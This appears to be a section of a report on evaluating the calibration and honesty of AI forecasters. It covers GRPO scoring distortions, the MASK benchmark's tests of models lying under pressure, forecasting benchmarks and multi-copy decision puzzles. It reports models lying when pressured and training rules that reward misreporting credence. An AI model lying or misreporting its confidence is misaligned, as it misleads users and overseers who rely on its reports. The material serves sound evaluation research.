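The training method can also spoil a proper score. In a common method called GRPO, the model gives several answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in the group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that this division can change which probability the training favours. Suppose the right probability is 0.2 and the model's answers vary slightly around it. The Brier scores then vary four times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore gives the cases where it happens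 only a quarter of their proper relative weight, and training pushes the reports towards

(0.2 × ¼) / (0.2 × ¼ + 0.8) ≈ 0.06.

Without the division, the target stays at 0.2. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top prediction was correct, so a test that counted only correct predictions would not have shown the damage.

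A badly chosen penalty can also encourage a model to misreport its credence. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests protecting calibration by penalising the distance between a model's confidence in its answer and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. This rule is improper because a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 minimises its expected penalty by reporting 1. If the penalty were the squared distance, the forecaster would do best to report 0.7.

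Even under a proper scoring rule, a single outcome is a noisy measure of how good a forecast is. If a die lands on six, a forecast that gave six a probability of 1 scores better than the correct forecast of 1/6, although it does much worse on average. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, therefore trained small models to match prediction-market prices. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's probabilities than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. But this training rewards a model for predicting what traders think, even when its own evidence supports a different probability.

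Profit is an even rougher guide to a forecast. Exaggerated forecasts can make money, and Yang and colleagues point out that more accurate ones can lose it. For example, if an event has a probability of 0.6 and its contract costs $0.50, a forecast of 0.45 leads to a sale that loses 10 cents on average. If every bet is the same size, the market price works like the user's threshold of 0.5, and all forecasts on the same side of it earn the same. *Trading-R1* (2025) trains a model on stock returns, with heavier penalties for predicting the wrong direction. The model chooses from five options, ranging from "strong sell" to "strong buy". An evaluator can't check a "strong buy" for calibration because it depends on the penalties as well as the probability that the share will rise.

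Training on accuracy has the opposite weakness. *The Losing Winner* describes a small model that learned to classify the next day's Bitcoin market more accurately but lost money trading on its predictions.

Profit and accuracy coincide in one kind of market that Gu and colleagues describe, where an automated dealer's prices follow a proper scoring rule. A trader who moves the price to her own probability in such a market can expect a profit equal to her advantage in accuracy over the old price. Kalshi and Polymarket instead match buyers with sellers, so profits there don't directly measure accuracy.

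### Finding out what a model believes

To score honesty, an evaluator needs evidence of a model's belief beyond the statement being checked. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, collected such evidence for 1,500 factual claims. They gave each model a task that pressured it to lie, such as writing a misleading press statement. Separately, they asked it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions for true-or-false claims. They counted a model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted its neutral answers, and as inaccurate if those neutral answers contradicted the facts.

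Lie rates for ten well-known models ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models are old now, but the opposite trends are good evidence that an accuracy test cannot replace an honesty test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) used the same approach and also found that greater scale and stronger reasoning did not guarantee honesty.

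MASK's overall honesty score is 1 minus the lie rate, so a model that always evaded the question would score 100 per cent. Ren and colleagues also report how often each model evaded or had no clear belief, which would reveal such a model. A broken model can also seem honest. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports low lie rates for one version of a model, but 32 per cent of that version's attempts to reason under pressure never finished, and about 10 per cent of its replies answered a question it had invented.

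*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers discarded questions that the model got wrong, so they tested only lies about things it knew. That suits a study of lie detectors, but a general test of honesty should keep those questions, because a model can also lie when its belief is false.

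These tests use definite facts, but a forecaster can also mislead by reporting a probability of 0.7 when its credence is 0.6. An evaluator could ask for the probability 25 times in neutral terms and 25 times with a reason to exaggerate. If answers typically vary by 0.05 and the averages are 0.60 and 0.70, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though a single answer of 0.65 would prove nothing. The reason to exaggerate must not be evidence about the event. A model that distorted its answers equally under both wordings would still pass.

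### What forecasting benchmarks score

Forecasting benchmarks mostly score accuracy or profit, not honesty. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) scored five models on 300 Kalshi questions and found calibration errors ranging from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2's result may partly reflect a misunderstanding. Each model had to answer yes or no, then state its confidence that the answer was "yes". When GPT-5.2 stated a confidence above 90 per cent, only a third of the events happened, but its yes-or-no answers were wrong only 28 per cent of the time. It must often have answered "no" and given a high number, which was probably its confidence in "no". An evaluator has to be sure what the number refers to before calling a report inaccurate or dishonest.

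The choice of questions also affects the score. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 216 Polymarket questions and compared their Brier scores with the market's. It used almost equal numbers of yes and no outcomes, although 83 per cent of the resolved markets in the pool had ended in no. This prevents a model from doing well by always saying no, but it makes calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated. Even if the selection were otherwise random, events to which a calibrated forecaster gave a probability of 0.3 would happen about 67 per cent of the time in the balanced set.

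Benchmarks that score profit measure forecasts and decisions together. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had models bet on a simulated football season and rewarded them for growing their money. Every model lost money on average, and the best lost 8 per cent. Poor forecasts, oversized bets and the bookmakers' margin of about 5 per cent could all have contributed. Grady and colleagues also graded how sophisticated the models' strategies were, using a rubric they wrote with the help of experts from betting funds. The highest score was 26.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), an agent using a small language model lost $110.62, while one that traded at random lost $5.13. The language model lost more in total because it traded 2,077 contracts and the random agent only 83. It lost about 5 cents per contract, while the random agent lost about 6.

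An evaluator can score honesty and decisions separately by recording the model's probability before each bet. The evaluator scores these probabilities, then calculates what a fixed betting rule would have earned with them. The difference between that amount and the model's actual profit is due to its decisions. *Beyond Forecasting* instead kept the forecaster fixed and changed the trading rules.

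### One event, many copies

When several copies of a model answer the same question, the evaluator has to decide whether to count each answer or each question as an independent observation. Turtel and colleagues collected five forecasts for each of their 965 questions, which gave them 4,825 forecasts but only 965 outcomes, so they estimated the uncertainty of their scores by resampling whole questions. If the five answers to each question had been identical, treating them as independent would have made the margin of error too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

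The average score depends on this choice if the number of answers is related to the outcome. Suppose ten copies of a model watch different parts of a power plant. In half of all incidents there is a fault, and nine copies, chosen at random, see a warning. In the other half there is no fault, and only one copy does. A copy that sees a warning should have a credence of 0.9 that there is a fault, and it reports 0.9.

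The warned copies report 0.9, and nine in ten of their reports come when there is a fault, so they are calibrated if the evaluator counts each answer separately. If the evaluator instead averages the warned copies' reports within each incident, 100 incidents give 100 forecasts of 0.9 but only about 50 faults. The warned copies' Brier loss is 0.09 per answer but 0.41 per incident. Training on the score per incident would teach a warned copy to report 0.5, which would mislead an engineer who had consulted only that copy. The two scores agree if the evaluator also includes the copies that saw no warning, because every incident then has ten answers.

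Now suppose the plant shuts down only if every copy that sees a warning requests it, and the copies can't consult each other. A shutdown saves £100,000 if there is a fault and costs £200,000 if there isn't. By the simple threshold rule, a copy should request a shutdown if its probability of a fault is above 200/(200 + 100), or about 0.67. One copy reports a 0.9 probability of a fault but doesn't request a shutdown. An evaluator who checks only whether the choice fits the report will conclude that the copy doesn't believe its report and mark it as dishonest.

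But the copy has chosen correctly. The value of a request depends on what the evaluator assumes about the others:

| Assumption | Value of requesting a shutdown |
|---|---|
| This copy alone controls the plant | 0.9 × £100,000 − 0.1 × £200,000 = £70,000 |
| The other copies make no request | −0.1 × £200,000 = −£20,000 |
| All warned copies follow the same policy, judged before any warning | ½ × £100,000 − ½ × £200,000 = −£50,000 |

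As in Psy-Kosh's problem, at least one copy always sees a warning, so a policy of requesting a shutdown when warned would close the plant in every incident. The action-guiding probability for this policy is 1/2, although each warned copy's credence is 0.9. The naive test assumes that the copy controls the plant by itself.

The evaluator must therefore say whether he is judging a single choice or a policy, and whether the copies' choices are linked. To measure the link, he can give many copies the same warning and count how often they choose alike. Copies of the same model may still choose differently if the model generates its answers with some randomness.

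To check the report of 0.9, the evaluator should offer a warned copy a separate bet that has no effect on the plant, such as a ticket that costs 80p and pays £1 if there is a fault. A copy that believes its report and wants the money should buy the ticket but still not request a shutdown.
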